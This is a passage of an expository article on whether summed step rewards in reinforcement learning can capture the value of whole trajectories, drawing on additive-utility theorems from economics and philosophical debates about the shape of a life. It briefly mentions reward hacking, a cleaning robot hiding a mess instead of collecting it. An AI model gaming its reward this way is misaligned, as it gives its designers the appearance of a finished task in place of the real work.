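# Can rewards summed step by step represent the value of a whole trajectory?

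## What does it mean to value a course of events by adding up step rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies programs which learn how to act from the results of their actions. The designer expresses a goal as numbers, called rewards, rather than telling the program what to do at each moment. The program receives these rewards one after another as it runs and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. A robot can learn to leave a maze this way, and a program can learn to play chess.

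The method assumes that the value of a whole course of events is the sum of the values of its moments. This often seems harmless, but some things seem good for a reason that no single moment contains, such as a promise someone makes and later keeps, or a skill that improves over years. It is not obvious that a sum can capture their value.

### Steps, rewards and returns

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state, meaning a description of the present situation, and takes an action, after which the environment moves to a new state. The designer chooses what the description includes, but a usable state has to include any fact about the past that affects what can happen next. In chess, for example, the position of the pieces does not settle whether a player may still castle, because that also depends on whether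 the king or the rook has moved before.

A trajectory, or history, is the full sequence of states (or observations, if the agent sees only part of the situation) and actions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A step reward is a single number for one step. It is a Markov reward if it depends only on the current state and action, or on the latest move from one state to the next. For example, a toll of 3 for crossing a bridge is a Markov reward of −3. A rebate on every tenth crossing is a history-dependent reward, unless the state includes a count of crossings.

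The return is the sum of the step rewards along a trajectory. Designers usually discount the later ones: they pick a discount factor, written γ and usually between 0 and 1, and multiply the value of everything after a step by it. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 2 − 0.9 + 0 + (0.729 × 4) = 4.016. Without discounting, it is 5. Reversing the order of the rewards leaves the undiscounted return at 5 but raises the discounted return to 4.648, because the 4 now comes first. A discounted sum therefore depends on order, but only because it gives an early gain more weight than a late one, regardless of what happens before or after the gain.

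Discounting also keeps the sum finite when an agent runs for ever. If the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step, the plain sum is infinite, but with γ = 0.9 it is 10. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that discounting favours finishing sooner, since with γ = 0.99 a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. He also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues to the next step. For tasks without an end, some researchers use the average reward per step instead of the discounted sum.

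The same policy can produce different trajectories by chance. Its expected return is the average of the possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that yields 12 half the time and 0 otherwise has an expected return of 6, so it ranks above a policy that always yields 5.

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards are a notation for preferences between behaviours. A reward of 7, for example, has no meaning apart from the preferences it stands for. Until the designer also chooses how to combine the rewards, they do not rank any behaviours.

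### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton turned this working practice into a general claim, now known as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and a scalar is a single number.

The claim is usually dated to 2004, the year Taha gives in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* when describing a conference session with Sutton. But *Agent-centric learning* (2025) traces the same words to 1998, and Abel and Herrmann (2025), in their Edinburgh lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, credit the computer scientist Michael Littman alongside Sutton.

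Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the hypothesis as one of three dogmas in the field that need examining, though they grant that each has played an important role.

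In the form researchers usually work with, Sutton's sentence contains at least five assumptions: value is one number, that number comes step by step, it depends on the present state, the numbers add up over time, and the totals are averaged over chance. A goal can violate any one of these and still satisfy the others.

Adding up step rewards gives each course of events a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Such numbers can't represent the view of a judge who thinks that a just sentence and a merciful one cannot be ranked against each other, but also denies that they are equally good. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as a case where philosophers have discussed this kind of incomparability. They distinguish it from indifference, which equal numbers can represent.

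Adding up step rewards also assumes that each step has a number of its own, which doesn't follow from the whole having one. A film critic can give a film four stars without having a rating for its thirty-seventh minute.

Sutton does not explicitly say that reward depends on the present state. Bowling and colleagues infer this from the word "received": if a reward takes the entire past to work out, the agent generally cannot determine it from what it has just observed. Yet judging whether an ordinary goal has been met often requires more than the present state. Murphy gives the example of an agent in the video game Minecraft that is told to shear a sheep for its wool. A single state, or a single change of state, may not show whether the agent has done so. MineDojo, a research platform from 2022, therefore used a reward model trained to take a sequence of recent video frames and the goal in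 words as input.

Adding up step rewards can rank trajectories wrongly even when every step has a reward that depends only on the current state. Suppose a climber judges a three-day trip by its highest point, and each day's reward is the altitude of that day's camp. Camps at 3,000 metres on all three days add up to 9,000, and camps at 1,000, 1,000 and 5,000 metres add up to 7,000, but the climber prefers the second trip. Taking the maximum of the daily rewards instead of their sum would rank the trips correctly.

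Finally, valuing a course of events by adding up step rewards involves averaging the total over chance outcomes. Suppose a finance officer wants a department's yearly spending to stay close to 100. One department spends 100 every year, and another spends 0 or 200 with equal probability. Their expected totals are the same, but the officer has good reason to prefer the first. Abel and Ho point to recent work on goals of this type, where the aim is to keep a running total within a range.

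The commitments can fail separately, so a counterexample to the hypothesis does not necessarily count against adding. The Minecraft agent may need a longer record of what has happened, the climber a different way of combining the numbers, and the judge something other than a number. Bowling and colleagues therefore look for the exact conditions on preferences, stated as axioms, under which the hypothesis holds, rather than trying to affirm or refute it outright.

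### Two years, two crafts

To illustrate the problem of structure, suppose a person spends each of two years on one of two crafts, A or B. Staying with one craft for both years is worth 10, and switching is worth 4. The table gives the value of all four trajectories.

| | Second year at A | Second year at B |
|---|---|---|
| First year at A | 10 | 4 |
| First year at B | 4 | 10 |

Neither craft is better than the other. The 10 and the 4 are trajectory values, assigned to the two years together and not to either year alone. The difference might come from depth of skill or from commitment, but the arithmetic is the same either way. Expected values are also well defined. If someone chooses a craft by tossing a fair coin at the start of each year, each trajectory has probability one quarter, so the expected value is 7. Replacing 10 and 4 with 1 and 0 would not change any comparison between trajectories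 or between gambles on them.

To express this with step rewards, a designer would have to assign one number to a year at A and another to a year at B so that the totals reproduce the table, or at least its ranking. Whether that is possible depends on whether the second year's numbers may differ from the first year's, and whether a year's reward may depend on what the person did the year before.

### Representation, learning and correctness

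When people complain that a reward function "doesn't work", they may mean any of several problems. In the craft example, the problem is that it is unclear whether any step rewards add up to the intended totals. This is a question of representation, and one can settle it on paper before any agent starts learning.

In practice, an agent may struggle to learn from a reward that represents its goal perfectly. If a lock has a ten-digit code and the reward is 1 for opening it, an agent that tries codes at random has one chance in ten billion at each attempt. Murphy describes the general problem as sparse reward, where the reward is zero almost everywhere, so even a correct one is hard to optimise. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that until the agent receives a nonzero reward, it has nothing to learn from and keeps acting at random. A common remedy is to replace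 the original reward with a more informative one.

Even when the sum represents the designer's stated goal exactly, that goal may be the wrong one. *Agent-centric learning* mentions a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of collecting it. If the designer rewarded the absence of visible mess, the sum represents that goal exactly and the robot may learn it fast, but the designer should have rewarded something else. Researchers call this reward hacking. A less obvious case is a maze robot that gets 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Escaping after ten steps or ten thousand returns 1, so the rewards don't favour speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent inside would fix that.

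Fixing one of these problems can cause another. Extra rewards for capturing pieces give a chess program feedback early on, but they may also teach it to capture pieces even when that loses the game. A proof that step rewards can represent some value is not evidence that the value is worth having, or that any agent will learn to pursue it.

### Why sums are so convenient

If addition is only one way of combining rewards, its dominance needs explaining. Much of the explanation is computational. A return has a simple recursive form: the return from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step on,

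Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁.

With the rewards 2, −1, 0, 4 and γ = 0.9, we can work backwards from the last step, which is worth 4. The step before it is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, the one before that −1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 2.24, and the whole sequence 2 + 0.9 × 2.24 = 4.016, as before.

The mathematician Richard Bellman built a method of planning, dynamic programming, on this kind of recursion in the 1950s. Write V*(s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s, and R(s, a) for the reward for taking action a there. Then

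V*(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ E V*(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E marks the average over the states that may come next. In words, the best an agent can do from here is to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted best value of wherever it leads. Suppose going left pays 1 and leads to a place from which the best possible return is 2, while going right pays nothing and leads to a place from which it is 5. With γ = 0.9, left is worth 2.8 and right is worth 4.5.

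Working backwards takes far less computation than comparing whole sequences of actions. With three states, two actions and fifty steps, there are 2⁵⁰ sequences, more than a million billion. A planner working backwards makes 300 evaluations, one for each action in each state at each step.

This shortcut is valid because the rewards are summed. Rewards already collected add the same amount to the total of every possible continuation, so they cannot change which continuation is best. Given the current state, the past does not affect future rewards either, because they are Markov. The best continuation therefore depends only on the current state, and an agent should act the same way there whether its earlier rewards were high or low.

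Adding up step rewards helps with learning as well as planning. An agent that does not know its environment can keep an estimate V(s) of each state's value and correct it after every step. Suppose the estimate for the present state is 3, the step's reward is 1, and the estimate for the next state is 4. With γ = 0.9, the step gives a new estimate of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for the present state. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way from 3 towards 4.6, without waiting for the trajectory to end. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and many reinforcement learning algorithms are based on it.

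Abel and Ho observe that the history of rewards has much more to do with such computational advantages than with what rewards can express. The success of the sum is therefore good evidence that it is a useful form for a goal, but rather weak evidence that all goals have that form. In the craft example, the best continuation does depend on the past. The second year is better spent at A after a year at A, and at B after a year at B, so anyone planning it has to know where the first year was spent.

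## When does the value of a sequence equal a sum of the values of its parts?

Economists took up this question around 1960, usually for sequences of a person's income or consumption over several years. They started from a ranking of whole sequences and looked for conditions under which they could assign each year its own value and reproduce the ranking by adding those values.

Write a sequence of n periods as x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), where x₁ is what happens in the first period, x₂ what happens in the second, and so on. A person's preferences are additively separable if there are functions u₁, …, uₙ, one for each period, such that the person prefers x to y exactly when

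u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ) > u₁(y₁) + u₂(y₂) + … + uₙ(yₙ).

Each function depends only on what happens in its own period. The functions can differ between periods, so a discounted return is a special case.

This definition concerns the ranking, which many sets of numbers can express. Suppose someone values two years by multiplying the years' comfort levels, which are positive numbers. The logarithm of that product is a sum of logarithms, and it puts the sequences in the same order. Preferences are additively separable if at least one of the functions that fit the ranking is a sum, as Fishburn (1970) explains in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*.

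A sum also saves work. In one of Fishburn's examples, ten periods with ten options each give ten billion sequences to evaluate, but a sum needs only 100 values. He warns, however, that additive values may not exist in some of the situations where analysts would most like to use them.

### Changing one period at a time

If a sum represents someone's preferences, the better option for one year cannot depend on what happens in the others. Take two sequences that both have c in the second year. The term u₂(c) appears in both totals and cancels, so only the first year decides between them. Replacing c with d in both sequences makes no difference. In symbols,

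(a, c) ≻ (b, c) exactly when (a, d) ≻ (b, d),

where ≻ means "is better than". The same has to hold for options in the second year when the first year is fixed. This condition is independence.

The two-craft example, where staying (AA or BB) was worth 10 and switching (AB or BA) 4, violates it. Suppose each year has its own reward function, r₁ for the first year and r₂ for the second. Since AA is better than AB,

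r₁(A) + r₂(A) > r₁(A) + r₂(B), so r₂(A) > r₂(B).

Since BB is better than BA,

r₁(B) + r₂(B) > r₁(B) + r₂(A), so r₂(B) > r₂(A).

No pair of numbers satisfies both, so no step rewards of this kind can represent the table. Discounting doesn't help, because a discount factor only multiplies r₂ by a positive number. Changing the 10 and the 4 doesn't help either, as long as staying remains better than switching.

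In Fishburn's example, someone prefers steak tonight if they will have chicken tomorrow, but chicken tonight if they will have steak tomorrow. This person wants variety, whereas the craft example favours repetition, but in both cases the value of an option in one period depends on what is chosen in the other.

Even when independence holds for each year, there may be no sum. Fishburn shows this with a case in which the first year has level 1, 2 or 3, the second has level 1, 3 or 5, and the value of the pair is x₁x₂ + x₁ raised to the power x₂:

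| | Second year at 1 | Second year at 3 | Second year at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year at 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First year at 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| First year at 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so a higher level is always better in either year, and independence holds. But (2, 1) and (1, 3) are both worth 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) are both worth 6. If a sum represented these preferences, then

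u₁(2) + u₂(1) = u₁(1) + u₂(3) and u₁(1) + u₂(5) = u₁(3) + u₂(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the common terms gives u₁(2) + u₂(5) = u₁(3) + u₂(3). This would make (2, 5) and (3, 3) equally good, but their values are 42 and 36.

### Debreu's theorem

The economist Gerard Debreu, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted 1983), found conditions under which independence is enough for the value of a sequence to equal a sum of the values of its parts. Fishburn's version of the theorem requires that the person can rank any two sequences, and that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Preferences must also be continuous, so that a tiny change to a sequence cannot make it jump in the ranking. Finally, the options in each period must have no gaps between them. Levels of income meet this requirement, but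 a choice between two crafts does not.

The theorem also requires independence for every group of periods, not only for single ones. For any group I, write (a, c) for the sequence with a in the periods of I and c in all the others. Then

(a, c) ≽ (b, c) exactly when (a, d) ≽ (b, d),

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". For example, someone choosing between two plans for the first and third years never needs to know what will happen in the second.

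Finally, at least three periods have to matter, meaning that changing any one of them alone sometimes makes a sequence better or worse. Under these conditions, Debreu's theorem guarantees that a sum represents the preferences.

With three periods, independence between groups rules out the problem that it allows with two. To see why, suppose we add a third year to the table above, at some level c, and that raising it to a higher level c′ exactly makes up for lowering the second year from 3 to 1, so that (1, 3, c) and (1, 1, c′) are equally good. We already know that (2, 1, c) is as good as (1, 3, c), so it is also as good as (1, 1, c′). These two sequences have the same second year, so by independence we can change it from 1 to 5 in both, which makes (2, 5, c) as good as (1, 5, c′). Since (1, 5) and (3, 1) are equally good with c in the third year, independence makes them equally good with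 c′ too, so (1, 5, c′) is as good as (3, 1, c′). We can also change the first year from 1 to 3 in both (1, 1, c′) and (1, 3, c), which makes (3, 1, c′) as good as (3, 3, c). So (2, 5, c) is as good as (3, 3, c), which contradicts the table.

When only two periods matter, a sum needs a stronger condition. On a graph with the first year's level on one axis and the second year's on the other, curves can connect the combinations that are equally good. If the value is a sum, stretching the two axes can turn all these curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu relied on a result by the mathematicians Gerhard Thomsen and Wilhelm Blaschke about when families of curves can be straightened in this way.

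If each period has only finitely many options, as in the craft example, Fishburn gives a condition that works for any number of periods. It concerns two equally long lists of sequences that contain the same options in each period, perhaps in a different order. If a sum represents the preferences, both lists have the same total value. So if every sequence but the last in the first list is no better than its counterpart in the second, the last sequence in the first list cannot be worse than its counterpart. Preferences that meet this condition for lists of every length are additively separable. Fishburn adds that checking lists of any single length is not enough for all finite cases.

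In Debreu's theorem, the functions u₁, …, uₙ are also nearly unique. Multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a constant to each preserves the ranking, but any other change would alter it. A gain in one year can therefore be meaningfully compared with a gain in another. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) later generalised the theorem by proving that, outside trivial cases, additive functions must be continuous whenever the preferences are.

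Checking independence for every group would take a long time, because ten years contain 1,022 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all ten. The economist William Gorman showed how to shorten the list in two 1968 papers, *The Structure of Utility Functions* and *Conditions for Additive Separability*. His central result is that if years 1 and 2 together are independent of the rest, and so is the overlapping pair of years 2 and 3, then independence also holds for each of the three years alone, for years 1 and 3 together, and for all three together. Repeating this step extends independence from the nine pairs of neighbouring years to all 1,022 groups. So if a person can always choose between plans for two neighbouring years without considering the other years, and Debreu's other conditions hold, a sum of yearly values can represent that person's preferences.

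Gorman's theorem requires the strict form of independence given above. Under a weaker form, changing the other periods can turn a preference between two options into indifference but can never reverse it. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) contains examples where the theorem fails under this weaker form.

### Stationarity and the discount factor

Debreu's theorem allows a different function for every year. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same reward function throughout and a constant discount factor, which requires one more condition. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, called it stationarity. Fishburn's version for a fixed number of periods uses some option e as a filler:

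(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, e) ≻ (y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, e) exactly when (e, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) ≻ (e, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

In words, if one plan is better than another, it is still better when both start one period later.

A sum can violate stationarity. Suppose a person weights income in three successive years by 1, 0.4 and 0.3. One unit this year is worth 1 and two units next year are worth 0.8, so the person prefers the smaller, earlier amount. If we delay both by a year, they are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and the person prefers the larger, later amount. These preferences are additively separable, but no constant discount factor fits them.

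With stationarity, the constant discount factor follows from the near-uniqueness of the functions. When two plans start at once, the functions u₁ to uₙ₋₁ rank them. When they start a year late, u₂ to uₙ rank them. Stationarity makes the two rankings identical, so the two sets of functions can differ only by a common positive multiple and by added constants. Call the multiple γ. Each year's function is then γ times the previous year's, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, and the value of a sequence is

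u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …

This is the discounted return from reinforcement learning, with u(x) as the step reward, apart from the assumption that the goal is a ranking of sequences of outcomes. The argument doesn't require γ to be less than 1. Fishburn notes that it can equal 1, when the person doesn't care about timing, or exceed 1, when later years count for more. For an infinite future, however, Koopmans proved that a few simple postulates, including continuity, stationarity and sensitivity to changes in consumption, imply impatience for at least some broad classes of consumption plans.

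Stationarity alone doesn't produce a sum. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) credits Koopmans with starting the study of recursive utility, where the value of a plan depends on present consumption and the value of everything that follows. A discounted sum has this form, but so does a value whose discount factor depends on this year's consumption. In general, no sum of separate yearly terms ranks plans the same way as the second value. It still has the recursive form that makes sums convenient, so one can still plan by working backwards.

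### Late goods and improvement

Some people prefer good things to come later. Fishburn suggests that they may want more pleasure from looking forward to them. A sum can represent this preference if it gives later years more weight. Without weights, the streams (2, 4, 6) and (6, 4, 2) both add up to 12. With weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the rising stream is worth 2 + 4.4 + 7.2 = 13.6 and the falling one 6 + 4.4 + 2.4 = 12.8. These weights are not stationary, because they don't grow by a constant factor. Weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 are stationary and also favour the rising stream.

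Weights can give one year absolute priority over another. If each of three years has a whole-number level from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 turn the sequence into a three-digit number. When two sequences are compared, the second year then matters only if their first years are equal, and the third only if their first two years are equal. Fishburn proves that this kind of ranking always has an additive representation when there are finitely many sequences.

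But giving later goods more weight differs from valuing improvement. If three years have weights of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, a score of 6 in the last year adds 7.2 whether the earlier years were good or bad. Someone who values improvement itself would value that 6 more after a 2 than after another 6.

Despite this difference, the two can lead to the same choices. Suppose each of two years is at level 2 or 6. One person adds the two levels, plus a bonus of 1 if the level rises. Another adds them without a bonus but first multiplies the second year's level by 1.1.

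| Levels | Sum plus a bonus for a rise | Weights of 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.2 |
| (6, 2) | 8 | 8.2 |
| (2, 6) | 9 | 8.6 |
| (6, 6) | 12 | 12.6 |

Both people rank the four streams in the same order, so nobody can tell the two people apart by their choices between guaranteed outcomes. A weighted sum represents the choices of the person who values improvement, although it misdescribes the reason for them.

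This works only because the levels are so far apart. Suppose the first year can also be at 4 or 4.5, and the second at 4.5. The person who gives the bonus values (4, 4.5) at 9.5 and (4.5, 4.5) at 9, so 4 is the better first year if 4.5 follows. If 2 follows, neither sequence rises, and 4.5 is the better first year, by 6.5 to 6. The better first year depends on the second, which violates independence, so no weights can represent the bonus once these levels are possible.

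### Gambles and additive independence

Comparing gambles can reveal the bonus even with only two levels. If a fair coin decides between (2, 6) and (6, 2), the average value with the bonus is (9 + 8) / 2 = 8.5. If it decides between (2, 2) and (6, 6), the average is (4 + 12) / 2 = 8. In both gambles, each year is equally likely to be a 2 or a 6, so the gambles differ only in which levels occur together.

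A sum gives such gambles the same average value, because that average is the average value of the first year plus the average value of the second, and each depends only on that year's odds. With weights of 1 and 1.1, both gambles average 8.4.

Fishburn turned this into an exact test, which assumes that a person ranks gambles by the average of some value V, defined on whole sequences, and that every combination of yearly options is possible. V is then a sum of yearly terms exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each option in each year the same probability. It is enough to check gambles with two equally likely outcomes. Fishburn called this an indifference condition, and decision theorists now usually call it additive independence.

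The proof for two years is short. Choose a reference sequence (a, b). For any sequence (x, y), a fair coin toss between (x, y) and (a, b) gives each year the same odds as one between (x, b) and (a, y). If the person is indifferent, then V(x, y) + V(a, b) = V(x, b) + V(a, y), which we can rearrange as

V(x, y) = V(x, b) + [V(a, y) − V(a, b)].

Since a and b are fixed, V(x, b) depends only on the first year and the bracketed term depends only on the second, so V is a sum. In the craft example, a coin toss between AA and BB has an average value of 10, and a coin toss between AB and BA has an average value of 4, even though both tosses give each craft an even chance in each year.

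The test is stricter than additive separability under certainty. A product of comfort levels is additively separable under certainty, because taking logarithms turns it into a sum without changing the ranking. But a coin toss between (2, 6) and (6, 2) always gives a product of 12, while one between (2, 2) and (6, 6) gives 4 or 36, an average of 20, so the person prefers the second. Taking logarithms would give both gambles the same expected value and so change the person's preferences. Since reinforcement learning ranks policies by their expected return, additivity under certainty is not enough for the rewards to rank them correctly.

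Fishburn doubted that people's preferences over income satisfy the condition. He compared two gambles over two years of income. The first gives an even chance of $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both. The second gives $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, with either order equally likely. He suspected that many people would prefer the second gamble, which guarantees one good year. He thought the condition might be more reasonable when the parts of a sequence are different kinds of things.

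That preference could also come from aversion to risk in the total, without any concern for order or improvement. Suppose someone values a stream by the square root of its sum. The coin toss between (2, 6) and (6, 2) always gives a total of 8, which has a value of about 2.83. The coin toss between (2, 2) and (6, 6) gives a total of 4 or 12, with an average value of about 2.73. This person prefers the first coin toss, as does the person who values improvement, but is indifferent between (2, 6) and (6, 2). Failing Fishburn's test therefore shows that V is not a sum, but doesn't identify the reason.

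Choices without risk can narrow down the explanation. The square root of a total ranks risk-free streams in the same order as the total. Aversion to risk in the total therefore cannot make someone prefer 4 then 4.5 to 4.5 in both years, but the bonus for a rise can. If that person also prefers 4.5 then 2 to 4 then 2, the years interact in their preferences even when nothing is uncertain.

When the test fails, a less demanding sum may still work. Fishburn also studied values that add up over overlapping groups, such as

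V(x₁, x₂, x₃) = v₁(x₁, x₂) + v₂(x₂, x₃).

A sum over neighbouring pairs of years can represent a bonus for every rise from one year to the next. This form exists exactly when the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each neighbouring pair the same odds. Someone who wants to finish in the craft they started with would not be indifferent. They would prefer a coin toss between AAA and BAB, which always achieves this, to one between AAB and BAA, which never does. Yet both gambles give years 1 and 2 an even chance of AA or BA, and years 2 and 3 an even chance of AA or AB. The sum would therefore give both gambles the same value, so it cannot represent this preference.

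### Real interactions and narrow descriptions

All these tests depend on how we describe what happens in each period. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked whether apparent interactions between times are real or appear because we have described the goods at each time too narrowly. In the craft example, we described the second year as "a year at A" or "a year at B". If we instead describe it as "continuing with the same craft" or "switching", we can give the first year a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 10 for continuing or 4 for switching. The sums then match the table.

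The philosopher Dale Dorsey defends a similar move for well-being, arguing that how good a moment is for someone can depend on its relation to other moments. On his view, winning a college football trophy is better for a player who has trained for years than for someone who wins it by accident. In *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, Brown objects that such relations run in both directions in time. If later success makes an early struggle less bad, then how well someone was doing during the struggle depends on what happened afterwards, which Brown finds implausible. In the craft example, we avoided this by assigning the whole difference in value to the second year, when it is settled whether the person has continued. A reward designer can do that, but a theory of well-being has to explain why the benefit belongs to that year.

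Redescribing the parts can also make additivity trivial. Suppose we distinguish four kinds of second year: "A after A", "B after A", "A after B" and "B after B". Each occurs in only one sequence, so we can give it whatever reward that sequence needs, and a sum will fit any table of values. In Fishburn's mathematics for two periods, additivity restricts the values only if some of the sequences form a closed loop, in which each differs from the next in one period, alternately the first and the second. AA, AB, BB and BA form such a loop, but the four redescribed sequences do not.

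The descriptions "continuing" and "switching" do allow a test, because either can follow a first year at A or at B. A sum works for the craft example because continuing is worth 6 more than switching in both cases. If staying at B were worth 12 instead of 10 and nothing else changed, continuing would be worth 6 more than switching after a year at A but 8 more after a year at B, so a sum would not work even with these broader descriptions.

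## Does the order of good and bad times change how good a life is?

Philosophers disagree about whether the value of a human life is the sum of the values of its moments, or whether the way those moments fit together can make the life better or worse. They are arguing about well-being, which is how good a life is for the person who lives it, rather than how moral, useful or interesting it is.

### Velleman's case against the sum

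Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, followed by success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a happy childhood and early triumphs, followed by disaster and a miserable old age. Each moment in one life has an equally good counterpart in the other, so the sums are equal. Velleman expects most people to think the improving life is better, but his argument only requires that people could reasonably prefer one life to the other. He thinks they clearly can, and they couldn't if a life were worth the sum of its moments.

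*The Significance of a Life's Shape* (Dorsey, 2015) quotes a numerical example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life passes through five twenty-year periods at well-being levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another passes through the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 250. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, its sum would be higher, so anyone who judges lives only by their sums would have to call it the better life.

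The philosopher Michael Slote had already discussed a similar pair in *Goods and Lives* (1982). One politician reaches high office late, after years without power. Another holds the same office when young, loses it and never regains it. Slote thought the first politician had the more fortunate life because goods that come late count for more. He also thought the prime of life counts for more than childhood or old age. Winning a shuffleboard tournament in retirement, for example, is good for that period but hardly matters to the life as a whole.

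Velleman doubts that timing alone matters. Suppose a politician knows nothing about his life, not even his present age, and can choose whether ten successful years come in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent. He would start to care if he learned that the later success would be the high point of a long rise, while the earlier one would come just before a collapse. On Velleman's account, what an event contributes to a life depends on its meaning, which other events can change. If the politician won the lottery and retired instead of winning an election, he might be just as well off from day to day, but his years of campaigning would have led to nothing.

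Velleman uses the same idea to explain why people want to learn from their misfortunes. Learning a lesson from a tragedy gives the tragedy a useful place in the person's life, which learning an equally good lesson from an encyclopedia does not. If a life's value were just a sum over its moments, the lesson from the tragedy would be worth no more than the one from the encyclopedia.

Velleman compares two lives that improve by the same amount at the same time. In one, ten unhappy years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows at once. In the other, the couple stay together after ten unhappy years, and those years become the foundation of a happy marriage. Suppose well-being in both lives is at level 2 during the bad years and level 8 for the next thirty. Any rule that uses only the list of levels gives both lives the same value, whether it adds the levels, gives later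 ones more weight or rewards improvement. Velleman still thinks the life with the mended marriage is better. If he is right, knowing how well off someone was at every moment, and in what order, isn't enough to tell how good their life was.

The divorced person's frustrated desire to make the first marriage work might explain the difference. To answer this objection, Velleman supposes that during the bad years both people also had an equally strong desire to start again with someone else. Each ending then fulfils one desire and frustrates the other, but he still prefers the ending in which the person's efforts succeed.

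Velleman also explains why adding up the values of moments might not give the value of a life. A second egg roll is worth less than the first, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the roll and the sauce separately. When we judge how well off someone is at a moment, we consider only that moment, so we miss similar interactions between moments. He compares adding these judgements to working out how unusual someone is from the rarity of red hair and the rarity of a hot temper, without asking how often the two occur together.

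Velleman also rejects the reverse calculation, which values the whole life first and then divides that value among its moments. People live from moment to moment, but they also have a whole life to lead. He therefore thinks that they have two separate interests, in being well off now and in having a good life, and that neither can be worked out from the other.

The general idea is older. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore used the term "organic unity" for a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. He held that a part keeps its own value in every whole, so the difference belongs to the whole. Franz Brentano thought that a process going from bad to good is better than one going from good to bad, even if their sums are equal, and Roderick Chisholm later treated this as a case of organic unity. But Brentano's principle concerns only direction, so it doesn't explain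 why one of Velleman's two marriages would be better than the other.

### Four explanations of the better life

People who agree that the rising life is better can disagree about why. In a typical rising life, the good times come late, gains outweigh losses, efforts succeed, and early events contribute to later ones. Any of these might explain the preference.

Slote's weights for later goods are one explanation. The philosopher Joshua Glasgow, whom Dorsey also quotes, offers another. He holds that a gain in well-being is good in itself and a loss is bad in itself. Someone who falls from a high level to a low one is therefore worse off because of the fall as well as the low level.

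Both explanations can be written as sums. Slote's is a weighted sum. For Glasgow's, suppose that each gain adds a tenth of its size to the value of a life and each loss subtracts a tenth. Temkin's rising life contains four gains of 20, which add 8 and bring its total to 258, while the falling life comes to 242. A rise followed by an equal fall cancels out, so the net amount that gains and losses add depends only on the difference between the first level and the last. Multiplying the first level by 0.9 and the last by 1.1, and leaving the others unchanged, therefore gives the same totals. So if gains and losses count equally, valuing them is equivalent to giving the start of a life less weight and the end more. If losses count for more than gains, no set of weights gives the right total for every life.

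If gains and losses counted at more than their full size, the first period would have a negative weight, and a worse childhood would make a life better. Velleman objects that with weights like Slote's, a happy enough childhood could make up for any disaster in middle age. He thinks some turns of events do harm that no amount of happiness at other times can offset.

Dorsey tests both explanations on cases where well-being rises without any achievement or story behind it. He first compares two weekends. In one, a person has a wonderful Friday, is badly hung over on Saturday and feels slightly better on Sunday. In the other, the hangover takes up Friday and Saturday, and the wonderful day is Sunday. If later goods or gains matter, the weekend that ends well should be better, but Dorsey sees no difference. He also imagines two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate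 pleasure. One machine raises the pleasure twice a year and the other lowers it twice a year, but both people get the same total pleasure. Again, he thinks the order doesn't matter.

The weekend example is weak evidence, because any benefit from ending well might be too small to notice over three days. According to Dorsey, Glasgow accepts that the weekend that ends well is better. The example of the machines is harder for him, because the rise is large and lasts a lifetime.

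Dorsey also compares two real sporting careers. Jack McKeon spent decades managing baseball teams and won the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins, a football player, peaked at 33 and later became a sports broadcaster. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life for its later peak, because both men succeeded at what they set out to do. He concludes that improvement over a lifetime is not good in itself, but is often a sign of something that is, such as a successful long-term project.

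Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to say what makes the connections between events valuable. He proposes a formula for the value that an event has as part of a person's story:

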